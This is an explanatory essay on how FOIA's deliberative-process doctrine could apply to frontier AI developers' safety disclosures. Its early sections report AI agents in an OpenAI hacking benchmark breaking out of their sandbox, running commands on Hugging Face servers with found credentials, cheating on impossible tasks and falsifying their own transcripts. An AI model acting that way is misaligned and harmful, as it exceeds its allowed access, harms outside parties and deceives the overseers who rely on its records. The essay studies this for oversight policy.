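# Separating Factual Safety Findings from Internal Deliberation in Frontier AI Developers' Disclosures

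## What frontier developers record, and who asks to see it

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and record the results and anything that goes wrong. Their staff also argue, in memos, chat threads and meetings, about what the results mean and what to do next. Regulators have begun to demand the test results and incident records, but whether they should also get the internal arguments is less settled. US law lets government agencies withhold much of their internal debate while releasing the facts. A legislature could in principle write a similar rule for AI companies, requiring them to disclose what they measured and what happened but letting them withhold what staff said to one another while deciding.

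### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps) had to exploit a given software flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' actual abilities. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat.

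OpenAI later described what followed in a technical report. The agents all had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it to leave one another messages. From July 8 they exploited a flaw in it to get onto the public internet, where they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13 agents ran their own commands on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report after it finished a review conducted with outside advisers and overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

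That 37-page report came out on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A 91-page outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Two of its three writers work for METR, which evaluates frontier models and informs the public about their risks, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked and less to steal its answers.

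Both accounts deal mostly with what the agents did, and human decisions appear at only a few points. An important one came on June 27, eleven days before the main sequence began, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence was not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Its account of June 27 doesn't give the reasons for the on-call staff's advice, but the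 company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them, as the Associated Press reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

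In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these claims are so far only one party's allegations.

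The foreseeability claim makes internal discussion relevant. An alert log can prove that a warning existed on June 27, but it can't show how the people who read the warning understood it. They may have taken the message board for a curiosity, or somebody may have wanted to stop the run and lost the argument. The logs could be enough if a court decides that a careful company would have seen the danger, whatever its staff thought. But California also alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the obvious evidence of what a company knew is what its employees wrote to each other.

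Other disputes in the case don't require evidence of anyone's opinion. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Timestamps and the emails between the two companies should settle who told whom.

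Before it sued OpenAI, California served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for records, at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that list is complete, OpenAI has provided no internal memos. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

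### The documents

Six kinds of document come up repeatedly in arguments about disclosure.

| Document | What it holds | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | The raw record of a test: the task, the model's outputs and commands, the score | Staff, sometimes an invited evaluator |
| System card | A report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, issued with the model | Anyone |
| Risk report | A periodic argument about how much risk the developer's models pose | Anyone, often with redactions; a few readers get a fuller version |
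| Safety framework | Standing policy on which capability levels trigger which safeguards | Anyone |
| Incident report | A timeline of something that went wrong, with causes and repairs | Staff, a regulator or the public, depending on the case |
| Internal review memo | Analysis, advice or objections that staff write before a decision | Staff |

The evaluation log is the most factual of these records and the review memo the most deliberative. The rest mix fact and deliberation. A system card, for instance, may put a table of measured scores next to a threshold determination, which is the developer's judgment about whether a model has reached a capability level that calls for extra safeguards.

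OpenAI's incident report shows how closely facts and assessments can be mixed. It includes the fact that agents ran commands on 41 server workers and the assessment that early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The June 27 entry is harder to classify because it records the fact that staff gave a particular opinion that day. A rule that protects advice would presumably let OpenAI delete that sentence, although it may be the most informative one in the timeline for anyone asking whether the company could have prevented the attack.

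Even the logs need some interpretation. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that the agents under study had worked out how to falsify their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. A statement such as "700 agents took part" therefore depends on choices about how to count and which records to trust. Unlike a manager's hunch about whether to stop a run, though, it is a finding about what happened, and other people with the same transcripts could check it.

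### The audiences

The public, a regulator, an outside evaluator and a court can each want these documents, and a rule need not treat them alike.

Developers still largely decide what the public sees. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that discovers something alarming in testing may not have to tell the public unless the discovery involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific reporting rule. State laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to narrow that gap.

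Regulators can compel documents and often read them without publishing them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from a state working group, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish information about their systems and independent parties check the safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the approach into practice, describes companies disclosing the evidence behind their risk management and government bodies testing their claims. Regulators have also started seeking information on their own initiative. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) discusses California's subpoena of OpenAI alongside reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was likely to escalate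 a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

An outside evaluator usually gets access by invitation, on terms it negotiates with the developer. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For the Hugging Face investigation, its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than the public got. In return, OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs, and could remove any non-public information from the published text except a high-level account of the terms. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting and redaction,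 though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

METR would like such investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards running, then look for root causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could release basic facts sooner. A facts-only rule would easily fit the narrower inquiry. Assessing countermeasures is harder to fit under that rule because it may require the developer's reasons for choosing them.

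Courts have the broadest access to a company's files. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal messages, unless a privilege covers them. A judge can restrict who reads the material, but trial exhibits often become public. Similarly, documents that a company gives to a state agency can become the agency's records, which a journalist may then request under a public-records law. Anyone drafting a rule for regulators therefore has to consider who else might later obtain the documents.

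### Reasons for keeping a record back

Developers have four quite different reasons for withholding documents, and a black bar on a page looks the same whichever one lies behind it.

Trade secrecy protects information that competitors could use. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' written reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published version to thirty extracts, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures for the same reason. None of this was done to protect employees' feelings or frankness, since the extracts came from models.

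The security case for secrecy depends on what an attacker could do with the information. On July 6, OpenAI privately reported the early July Artifactory flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, because a working exploit endangers every other user until JFrog fixes the flaw. Unlike a trade secret, information withheld for security can often be released after a natural end point, such as a fix.

Legal privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a related doctrine protects material that a party prepares for litigation. OpenAI writes that its response involved outside counsel and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies commonly hire investigators through their lawyers, partly because doing so strengthens a later claim that the investigators' work is privileged. The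 phrase doesn't show that OpenAI has made such a claim. Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so telling a lawyer the date of a break-in doesn't let a company withhold that date.

The case for protecting internal deliberation rests on a claim about behaviour, called the candour argument: if engineers expect a regulator or a newspaper to read their memo, they will write a blander one or none, and the decision will be worse. The argument applies even when the document contains no secret code, usable exploit or legal advice.

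One memo can raise all four concerns. Suppose an engineer had written a memo on June 27 recommending an end to the ExploitGym run. It might describe an unrepaired flaw, mention an unreleased training method and quote the company's lawyer. Without those passages, the memo would still contain a recommendation that somebody accepted or rejected, and the reasons for it. Anyone writing a facts-only rule has to decide whether a regulator should be able to read that remaining text, and the other three grounds for secrecy don't help with that decision.

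### A doctrine made for government

The obvious model for protecting developers' internal deliberation is the deliberative process privilege, the US doctrine that lets government agencies withhold material that is both predecisional (written before a decision) and deliberative (part of the give-and-take of reaching it). But the privilege belongs to government, so OpenAI can't invoke it if California demands its papers. A legislature would have to write a similar protection for companies into statute.

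Borrowing the privilege for private companies is complicated because agency records and company records have opposite defaults. Freedom-of-information law presumes that agency records are open, and the privilege is an exception to that presumption. A private company's records start out closed, so there is nothing to make an exception to until a law, subpoena or lawsuit opens them. A subpoena can compel opinions as well as facts, subject to the ordinary privileges, so a shield for deliberation would reduce what California can demand today. Regulators would gain from the bargain only if the same statute gave them a new right to the facts and let them use it early, without first opening an investigation or filing suit.

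## How freedom-of-information law separates facts from deliberation

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless it proves that one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 5 brings the deliberative process privilege into the Act. Courts have spent fifty years applying that privilege to raw data, staff critiques, draft findings and investigation reports, and anyone applying a facts-only rule to AI developers would have to sort the same kinds of document.

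### The steps of an Exemption 5 claim

The exemption covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a private party couldn't obtain by law in a lawsuit against the agency. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, courts take this to mean documents that are normally privileged in civil discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. A litigant with a pressing need can sometimes overcome a privilege, but a FOIA requester can't, because courts look only at whether an agency would routinely have to disclose that sort of document in discovery.

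First, the document has to come from inside government. Many courts stretch this to cover outside consultants who advise an agency at its request and do much the same job as its employees, such as an expert reporting to a regulator on safe levels of lead in workplaces. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to protect letters and papers that several Indian tribes had sent to the Department of the Interior about the allocation of scarce water. The tribes had "their own, albeit entirely legitimate, interests in mind", and they wanted a benefit that would leave less for other applicants. Lower courts have since sometimes been more lenient. In 2012 a federal judge let an agency withhold papers it had exchanged with a supplier of security scanners that hoped to sell it more, because the supplier's interests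 weren't adverse to the government's.

An AI developer writing to its regulator resembles the tribes more than the lead expert. If OpenAI gave a federal agency an internal memo on a model's risks, Exemption 5 would probably not cover it, even if the memo was candid. The company would have to rely on another protection, such as Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. An evaluator hired by the agency to check OpenAI's tests would probably count as a consultant.

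*Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, illustrates the remaining steps. The document must be both predecisional and deliberative, and being a draft isn't enough to qualify. The FBI's draft slides for a White House presentation weren't deliberative, because they only described an existing policy.

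Even if a document passes both tests, the agency must release any passages it can reasonably separate from the protected ones. Most disputes about facts arise under this duty, which is called segregability.

Since 2016 the agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Department of Justice had urged agencies to adopt this "foreseeable harm" standard as a matter of policy in the 1990s. Congress made it law because it thought agencies were overusing their exemptions, above all the deliberative process privilege. The 2016 amendments also ended the privilege for records at least 25 years old when requested. A limit that long would make no practical difference to AI developers, whose models go out of date within months or a few years.

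Courts give three reasons for the privilege, all meant to produce better decisions. It lets staff offer frank advice without fear of ridicule or reprisal, which is the candour argument. It keeps proposals from getting out before the agency has finished or adopted them. It also keeps the public from mistaking an argument someone raised for the agency's real reason. The worry about confusion seems weaker when the reader is a regulator, who can ask the company which memo it followed.

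### Facts inside advice

The Supreme Court's *EPA v. Mink* (1973) drew the basic line between fact and advice in a dispute over an underground nuclear test on Amchitka Island, Alaska. In July 1971 a newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting recommendations about the test. Congresswoman Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues sued for nine documents that officials had prepared for him. Six were classified, and the Court held that a separate exemption for classified material protected them in full. The other three were two papers from the Council on Environmental Quality and a letter from the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

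On those three, the Court held that Exemption 5 doesn't protect "purely factual material" that an agency can separate from a memo without revealing the advice. It relied partly on the exemption's drafting history. An early version covered only memos "dealing solely with matters of law or policy". Agencies objected that a single fact in a memo would then make all the advice in it public, and the Federal Aviation Administration pointed out that few records contain no facts. Congress dropped the word "solely". The Court accepted that this change kept mixed memos from becoming public in full, but it refused to infer that an agency could hide facts by putting them in the same memo as opinions.

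Later that year, the Seventh Circuit applied the distinction in *Comey v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973) to a committee that advised the government on nuclear reactor safety, work similar to AI evaluation. Under the ruling, the Commission couldn't withhold purely factual sections of the committee's internal memos if it could separate them from the rest.

Mink gained little from winning on the principle. The government set off Cannikin on November 6, 1971, more than fourteen months before the ruling, and the Court only sent the case back so that officials could try again to justify their secrecy. A regulator that had to go to court for test results could likewise still be waiting for them long after the model was released.

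### Why final reasons come out

The law requires agencies to release some of their opinions as well as facts, under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*

The National Labor Relations Board hears complaints of unfair labour practices, but its General Counsel decides which complaints to bring. When somebody files a charge, the General Counsel's office may send the regional office an internal memo with the decision and the reasons for it. The retailer Sears asked for these memos. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency had to release memos refusing to bring a complaint, because they ended the case with no possibility of review. The agency could withhold memos ordering a complaint, because the Board had yet to decide those cases.

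The Court had two arguments for disclosing the refusals. The privilege exists to protect the quality of decisions, and it is hard to see how an explanation written after a decision could affect that decision's quality. The public also has a much stronger interest in the reasons an agency acted on than in those it considered and dropped. The Court called the reasons an agency acts on its "working law", and thought Congress had clearly meant to prevent secret law. On its *Advice Memos* page, the NLRB still publishes memos that direct regional offices to dismiss charges, and it cites the case as the reason.

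If a developer released a model after deciding that it hadn't reached a dangerous capability level, a rule that faithfully copied Exemption 5 would require the company to disclose its test scores and the reasons for its decision, but would let it keep private the advice staff gave for and against. Under *Sears*, an agency that expressly adopts a memo in its final decision can no longer withhold it, so a developer whose system card relied by name on an internal memo would have to disclose that memo. A rule that gave regulators only facts would therefore require less disclosure than the government doctrine it borrowed from.

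The analogy is imperfect because part of the Court's concern was that people should be able to read the law they live under, and a company's decision to release a model isn't law. The argument about the quality of decisions carries over better, although executives who expect to publish their reasons might write them for show. The Supreme Court noticed a similar problem, since a final opinion also guides later cases and its author knows that. But it thought disclosing final opinions posed a negligible risk to frank advice.

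### Reports of what happened

An incident report is harder to separate into facts and deliberation than a memo with some facts in it, because the entire report is an account of events. In *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Cir. 1982), Playboy sought the facts in a 302-page report by a Justice Department task force on Gary Thomas Rowe, an FBI informant inside the Ku Klux Klan. Journalists had reported allegations that Rowe committed violent crimes while working for the FBI, and had suggested that he fired the bullet that killed the civil rights worker Viola Liuzzo in 1965. The task force reviewed about 800 volumes of FBI records and conducted 64 interviews.

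The department argued that the task force had chosen and weighed evidence throughout, so the narrative was itself deliberation. The court replied that anyone writing a report has to select facts, so if selection made a report privileged, every factual report would be. The court also gave weight to the task force's job, which was to find out what had happened so that the Attorney General could tell Congress. The department did win a smaller point. The trial judge had let it delete only passages specifically labelled as conclusions, recommendations, opinions or advice, but the appeals court said it could delete unlabelled ones too.

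By this reasoning, most of OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face break-in would count as fact. *Playboy* doesn't settle how to treat the June 27 entry, which records the on-call staff's advice as one of the day's events. Under Exemption 5, advice doesn't lose its protection just because the decision has been made.

### When choosing the facts is a judgment

The same court had considered largely factual documents eight years before *Playboy*, in *Montrose Chem. Corp. v. Train* (D.C. Cir. 1974). After a long EPA hearing about the pesticide DDT, the agency's Administrator had to decide the case and asked staff to summarise the evidence. Montrose, which made DDT, sued to see the summaries. Everyone agreed that they were largely compilations of fact, without conclusions or recommendations. The court still let EPA withhold them, because they would reveal which evidence the Administrator's aides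 considered important, and so how he went about deciding.

In *Playboy* the D.C. Circuit reconciled the two cases by considering the purpose of each document. EPA staff wrote their summaries solely to help an official make a complex decision, while the task force wrote the Rowe report to inform. This distinction works when a document has only one purpose, but many reports inform an official who must then make a decision.

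*Mapother v. Department of Justice* (1993) concerned a report on the wartime record of Kurt Waldheim, then Austria's president. Justice Department staff had written it to help the Attorney General decide whether to bar him from entering the United States. The D.C. Circuit protected most of the report because the staff had selected its facts from a mass of documents with that decision in mind. But it ordered the release of a chronology of Waldheim's military service, drawn from the same archive, which listed the essential dates and postings without taking a point of view.

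A year earlier, in *Petroleum Information Corp. v. Department of the Interior* (1992), the court had refused to protect a government database from disclosure. The Bureau of Land Management was building a computer file of legal descriptions of public land from its paper records, and a company that sold information to the oil industry asked for a copy. The bureau objected that the file was unfinished and might contain mistakes. Building it had required choices about how to organise and correct the data, but the court regarded these as technical choices with no real bearing on policy. The court added that the bureau could attach a warning if it worried that errors would confuse people.

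The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Deliberative Process Privilege*, a guide for people who file FOIA requests, collects rulings for and against withholding factual material. In one, the D.C. Circuit let an agency withhold factual summaries that staff had "culled" from a much larger body of material. In another, from 2023, the tax authority had to release a chronological collection of a taxpayer's statements during an audit because the government hadn't explained what judgment went into compiling it. A federal judge in Arizona also rejected the Forest Service's claim that the privilege covered the raw data behind a study of goshawk nests. The agency argued that releasing the data might lead people to disturb the birds, which might spoil the study and affect its management decisions, but the judge called this argument "tenuous".

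Evaluation logs resemble the goshawk data, and a complete table of scores resembles the land database. But if a safety team picks five alarming transcripts out of ten thousand and sends them to the executives who will decide whether to release a model, the choice of those five amounts to advice, even though every transcript is factual. Under *Montrose* and *Mapother*, an agency in the developer's place could probably withhold the selection.

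How much this matters depends on what else the reader can get. In *Montrose*, the evidence was already in the public hearing record, so the company was denied only the agency's shortlist. A regulator that received neither the shortlist nor the logs could not find out what the executives had known. Protecting selected facts therefore seems tolerable only if the same reader can see the records they were selected from. Even then, the regulator would have to find the five transcripts again, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed AI agents to get through far fewer than ten thousand.

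The problem also comes up within single sentences. Courts let an agency withhold a fact that is "inextricably intertwined" with deliberation, meaning that releasing the fact would reveal the advice. A memo might report that ten test runs failed and then argue that only three of the failures matter. An agency could release the number of failures but not the claim that only three matter, because that claim is the writer's opinion.

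### Staff criticism of a safety study

A court may treat technical criticism as opinion, even if the engineer who wrote it sees it as fact. In 1990 Congress told EPA to consult the Department of Transportation about safety and then require cars to have equipment that captures fuel vapour during refuelling. A July 1991 study by the department's highway safety agency concluded that the equipment would make cars less safe. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, then asked EPA for its staff's analysis of the study.

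EPA found 66 documents and released most of them. It withheld eleven in full and parts of three others. The withheld material included a point-by-point critique of the study, comments in the margins of two copies, and an evaluation of experimental techniques used to study fire safety. In March 1992, while the association was still trying to get the documents, EPA decided not to require the equipment and cited the study as evidence that the equipment would be unsafe.

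In *American Petroleum Institute v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that critiques by EPA staff were privileged. The staff had been debating the merits of a study and the safety of equipment on the way to a decision, and the judge treated their criticisms as opinions on policy or legal matters. But EPA had not adequately explained why it couldn't separate out any facts from the eleven documents it had withheld in full, so the judge told it either to release those facts or to justify withholding them. EPA had to do this despite its argument that the facts came from a study that was already public.

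An AI developer with the same protection could publish a reassuring test result and withhold an engineer's memo explaining that the test was badly designed. If the engineer had rerun the test and got a different score, that score would probably be a separable fact, but a criticism that the original test gave the model too little time or the wrong tools could stay private. A regulator would then need the full test set-up as well as the score to find the flaw independently.

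### A finding of harm that never became final

*Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) is probably the hardest case for anyone who wants safety findings disclosed. In 2011 EPA proposed a rule for the structures that draw in water to cool industrial equipment. These structures can kill fish and other aquatic animals. Legal Planet's *Deconstructing the Supreme Court's First Environmental Law Decision of the Year* (2021) explains that an agency must consult one or both of the federal wildlife services if its action could adversely affect a protected species. The services write a "biological opinion" on whether the proposal would jeopardise the species' continued existence.

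In 2013 staff drafted opinions on EPA's rule. King reports in *Barrett's First Ruling Hands Feds A Win In EPA Records Feud* that the Fish and Wildlife Service's draft found that the version then under consideration would harm protected plants and animals. The services didn't adopt the drafts and kept consulting EPA, which revised the rule. In 2014 they concluded in their final opinion that the revised rule wouldn't jeopardise any protected species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts.

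The Supreme Court ruled for the government by seven votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*, the drafts were privileged even if they contained the services' last views on EPA's earlier proposal. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that "they were last because they died on the vine" (Romoser, 2021, *In Barrett's first majority opinion, court sides with government in FOIA dispute*). The test was whether a document stated a position the agency had settled on. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that a draft finding of jeopardy serves the same function as a final one because the agency that receives it normally changes its plans. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the services could release any separable parts of the drafts.

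The same could easily happen with threshold determinations. A safety team might draft a conclusion that a model has reached a dangerous capability level. Senior staff ask for more work, and the final version concludes that it hasn't. If engineers changed the model or its safeguards in between, the case resembles EPA's, and the draft arguably served its purpose. It is much more worrying if only the conclusion changed. *Sierra Club* gives an outsider little help in distinguishing the two cases. Barrett did warn that an agency can't hide a decision that is final in practice by calling it a draft, but a requester would need some evidence that this had happened, and the best evidence may be in the draft.

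The scores behind the draft would probably be separable, so a regulator could still form its own view of them, but it wouldn't learn that the company's experts had once read the same scores as a sign of danger. A statute could go further than the government's own rule by requiring developers to report that a conclusion had changed, and what had changed in the model or the tests, without making them hand over the draft.

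### What counts as proof of harm

The Sierra Club made its request in 2014, so the harm test that Congress added in 2016 didn't apply. *Reporters Committee*, decided four months after *Sierra Club*, suggests that the test can greatly affect whether agencies may withhold drafts.

In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press staff member and sent a link to an anonymous suspect who had been emailing bomb threats to a school. The link installed software that revealed the suspect's location. After the public learned of this in 2014, the Associated Press and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, asked for the FBI's records. In the resulting case, the D.C. Circuit ruled on five sets of documents.

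| Documents | Privileged? | Harm shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about the FBI director's letter to the *New York Times* defending the tactic | Yes | Yes |
| Emails about changing the undercover policy | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts of an inspector general's report on the affair | Yes | No |
| The FBI's corrections of facts in the draft report | No | No |
| Draft slides describing existing policy | No | No |

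The government could withhold only the emails. The draft report was clearly privileged, but the evidence the government had offered was not enough to justify withholding it.

That evidence consisted mostly of general statements that disclosure would make staff less candid. The court called them boilerplate and found nearly the same sentences in a declaration the FBI had filed in an unrelated case in 2008, before the harm test existed. An agency has to explain how releasing a particular kind of information would damage a particular kind of discussion. It may group similar records, but it has to make the case for each group. It has to show that disclosure "would" do damage, and a possibility of damage or a fear of embarrassment is not enough. The court contrasted the FBI's declaration with the State Department's justification in an earlier case, which gave several detailed pages of explanation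 for deletions from two records totaling four pages.

The corrections of fact failed for a simpler reason. The FBI had made them on a form with blanks for the location of a statement in the draft report, the fact in question and the proposed correction. The form left no room for opinions, so there were no opinions to separate from the facts. Developers could similarly keep incident records on two forms, one for what happened and another for what staff thought about it. That would make a facts-only rule much easier to apply, but it would also let a company decide in advance which form an awkward observation went on.

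Agencies have met the harm test in other cases. Three weeks after *Reporters Committee*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the government's explanation for withholding records of Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation into the 2016 election, in *Leopold v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2021). In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024), the D.C. Circuit let the immigration service withhold the deliberative parts of officers' recommendations on whether to grant asylum. But in *BuzzFeed Inc. v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2022), the same district court ruled that the immigration enforcement agency had failed, on its second attempt, to justify withholding parts of two documents.

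Even the stricter standard doesn't require an agency to provide evidence that past disclosures made its staff write less frankly. The FBI won on its emails because top officials had been discussing sensitive undercover tactics during a public controversy. The court thought the likely harm was obvious from that setting and didn't ask for such evidence.

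## Executive privilege, and how a claim of privilege is checked or overridden

Prosecutors, litigants and congressional committees, unlike FOIA requesters, can sometimes overcome the deliberative process privilege by showing that they need a document. Their disputes with the government fall under executive privilege, a set of protections that let the executive branch withhold information from courts and Congress. Some cover military secrets, the identity of informers or open investigations. Two cover advice: the deliberative process privilege, which any agency can claim, and the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice to the President. A regulator investigating an AI developer is in a similar position to a prosecutor, so anyone writing a facts-only rule has to decide whether and how the regulator could override the protection.

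### The Nixon tapes

In 1974 the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in subpoenaed tapes of President Nixon's conversations for the trial of seven people, including former presidential assistants. Nixon's lawyer argued that courts had no power to review a President's claim of privilege, and that the privilege should prevail even if they did. In *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments.

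The Court accepted that Presidents need some confidentiality. It reasoned that people who expect the public to hear their remarks "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". As support, it cited "human experience" and, in a footnote, the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which met in private and whose records stayed sealed for more than thirty years.

But a privilege without exceptions would let a President withhold evidence that a criminal court needed. The Court reasoned that releasing a few relevant conversations would do little damage to the confidentiality of presidential advice in general, while withholding them could defeat a particular prosecution. It also doubted that advisers would become less frank because of "infrequent occasions of disclosure" in criminal cases.

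This reasoning supports access in a particular investigation much better than it supports routine access. California could argue that it needs a few OpenAI memos from June and July 2026, and that engineers elsewhere won't write differently because of one case. That argument wouldn't work for a law requiring every developer to file its memos each quarter. The comparison is also imperfect because California's suit is civil, and the Court expressly left civil suits and congressional demands undecided.

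The trial judge first had to examine the tapes in private, then give the prosecutor the relevant and admissible parts and return the rest under seal. The Court doubted that a judge's private inspection would do much harm to confidentiality.

### Advice to the President and advice to everyone else

The D.C. Circuit explained how the two privileges differ in *In re Sealed Case* (1997). President Clinton had White House lawyers look into allegations that Mike Espy, the Secretary of Agriculture, had accepted improper gifts. The White House published their report in October 1994. Three days later, a grand jury investigating Espy subpoenaed the documents used to prepare the report. The White House withheld 84 documents, none of which the President had seen.

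| | Deliberative process privilege | Presidential communications privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Whose discussions | Executive officials generally | The President, close White House advisers and some of their staff |
| Facts in the document | Open, unless inseparable from the advice | Protected |
| Papers explaining a decision already made | Open | Protected |
| What overcomes it | A flexible weighing of interests | A specific showing of need |
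| Suspected misconduct | Removes the protection | Doesn't remove the duty to show need |

The court gave two reasons for protecting the facts that presidential advisers collect. First, advisers who expect to be required to disclose whatever they learn may avoid thorough briefings so they can later deny knowledge. Second, the facts that people ask for often reveal the decision they are considering. The court admitted that the second problem arises at every level of government, but thought it more serious for the President.

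A legislature would face the same choice between protecting whole documents and protecting only some passages. The worry that disclosure rules discourage people from learning facts also applies to AI developers, since staff who must disclose every dangerous test result may prefer not to run the test. A law that required the tests would address this reluctance more directly than protecting whole documents, which would let a company keep a fact from the regulator by recording it only in a memo to its chief executive. The D.C. Circuit accepted the loss of facts because of the President's unique constitutional role, which a company's chief executive does not have.

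To override the presidential privilege, an investigator has to show that the documents probably contain important evidence and that equivalent evidence isn't practically available elsewhere. The prosecutor in the Espy case made two arguments. The court found the first insufficient because the prosecutor hadn't said whether the prosecutor's office had interviewed any Agriculture Department lawyers, even though the White House had disclosed that its files included notes of interviews with two of them. The court let the prosecutor try again on that argument. It accepted the second argument and redacted most of it from the published opinion.

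A regulator could easily pass this test for some of a developer's memos. Staff messages about the June 27 alert, for example, probably have no substitute as evidence of what OpenAI knew. The D.C. Circuit similarly wrote that when a White House adviser is personally under criminal investigation, a prosecutor can easily explain why no other evidence would be equivalent.

The court also held that publishing the final report didn't waive the privilege for the drafts and notes behind it. If it did, agencies might stop volunteering information for fear of exposing more sensitive papers. A rule for AI developers would need a similar provision, or their lawyers might advise them to publish less detailed incident reports.

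### When the discussion is the suspected wrong

According to *In re Sealed Case*, the deliberative process privilege "disappears altogether when there is any reason to believe government misconduct occurred", because shielding internal deliberations in those cases doesn't serve the public's interest in honest government.

FOIA requesters have had little success with the government misconduct exception. In a case about government scientists' drafts and peer-review comments, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2017) noted that the D.C. Circuit had never applied the exception to a FOIA request and that trial judges disagreed about whether they could. The next year a judge refused to apply it to State Department records about Hillary Clinton's private email, without deciding whether Clinton had done anything improper, according to Presnell on Privileges' *Court Rejects Govt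 Misconduct Exception in FOIA Request for Clinton Email Docs* (2018). In 2022 the D.C. Circuit let an agency withhold its discussions of a sham memo. The memo asked a second agency to act, and the first agency knew that the second would use the request to hide its real reason for acting. A series of posts on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment (2022) criticises that decision. According to one of them, the exception seems to have worked in only two reported FOIA cases.

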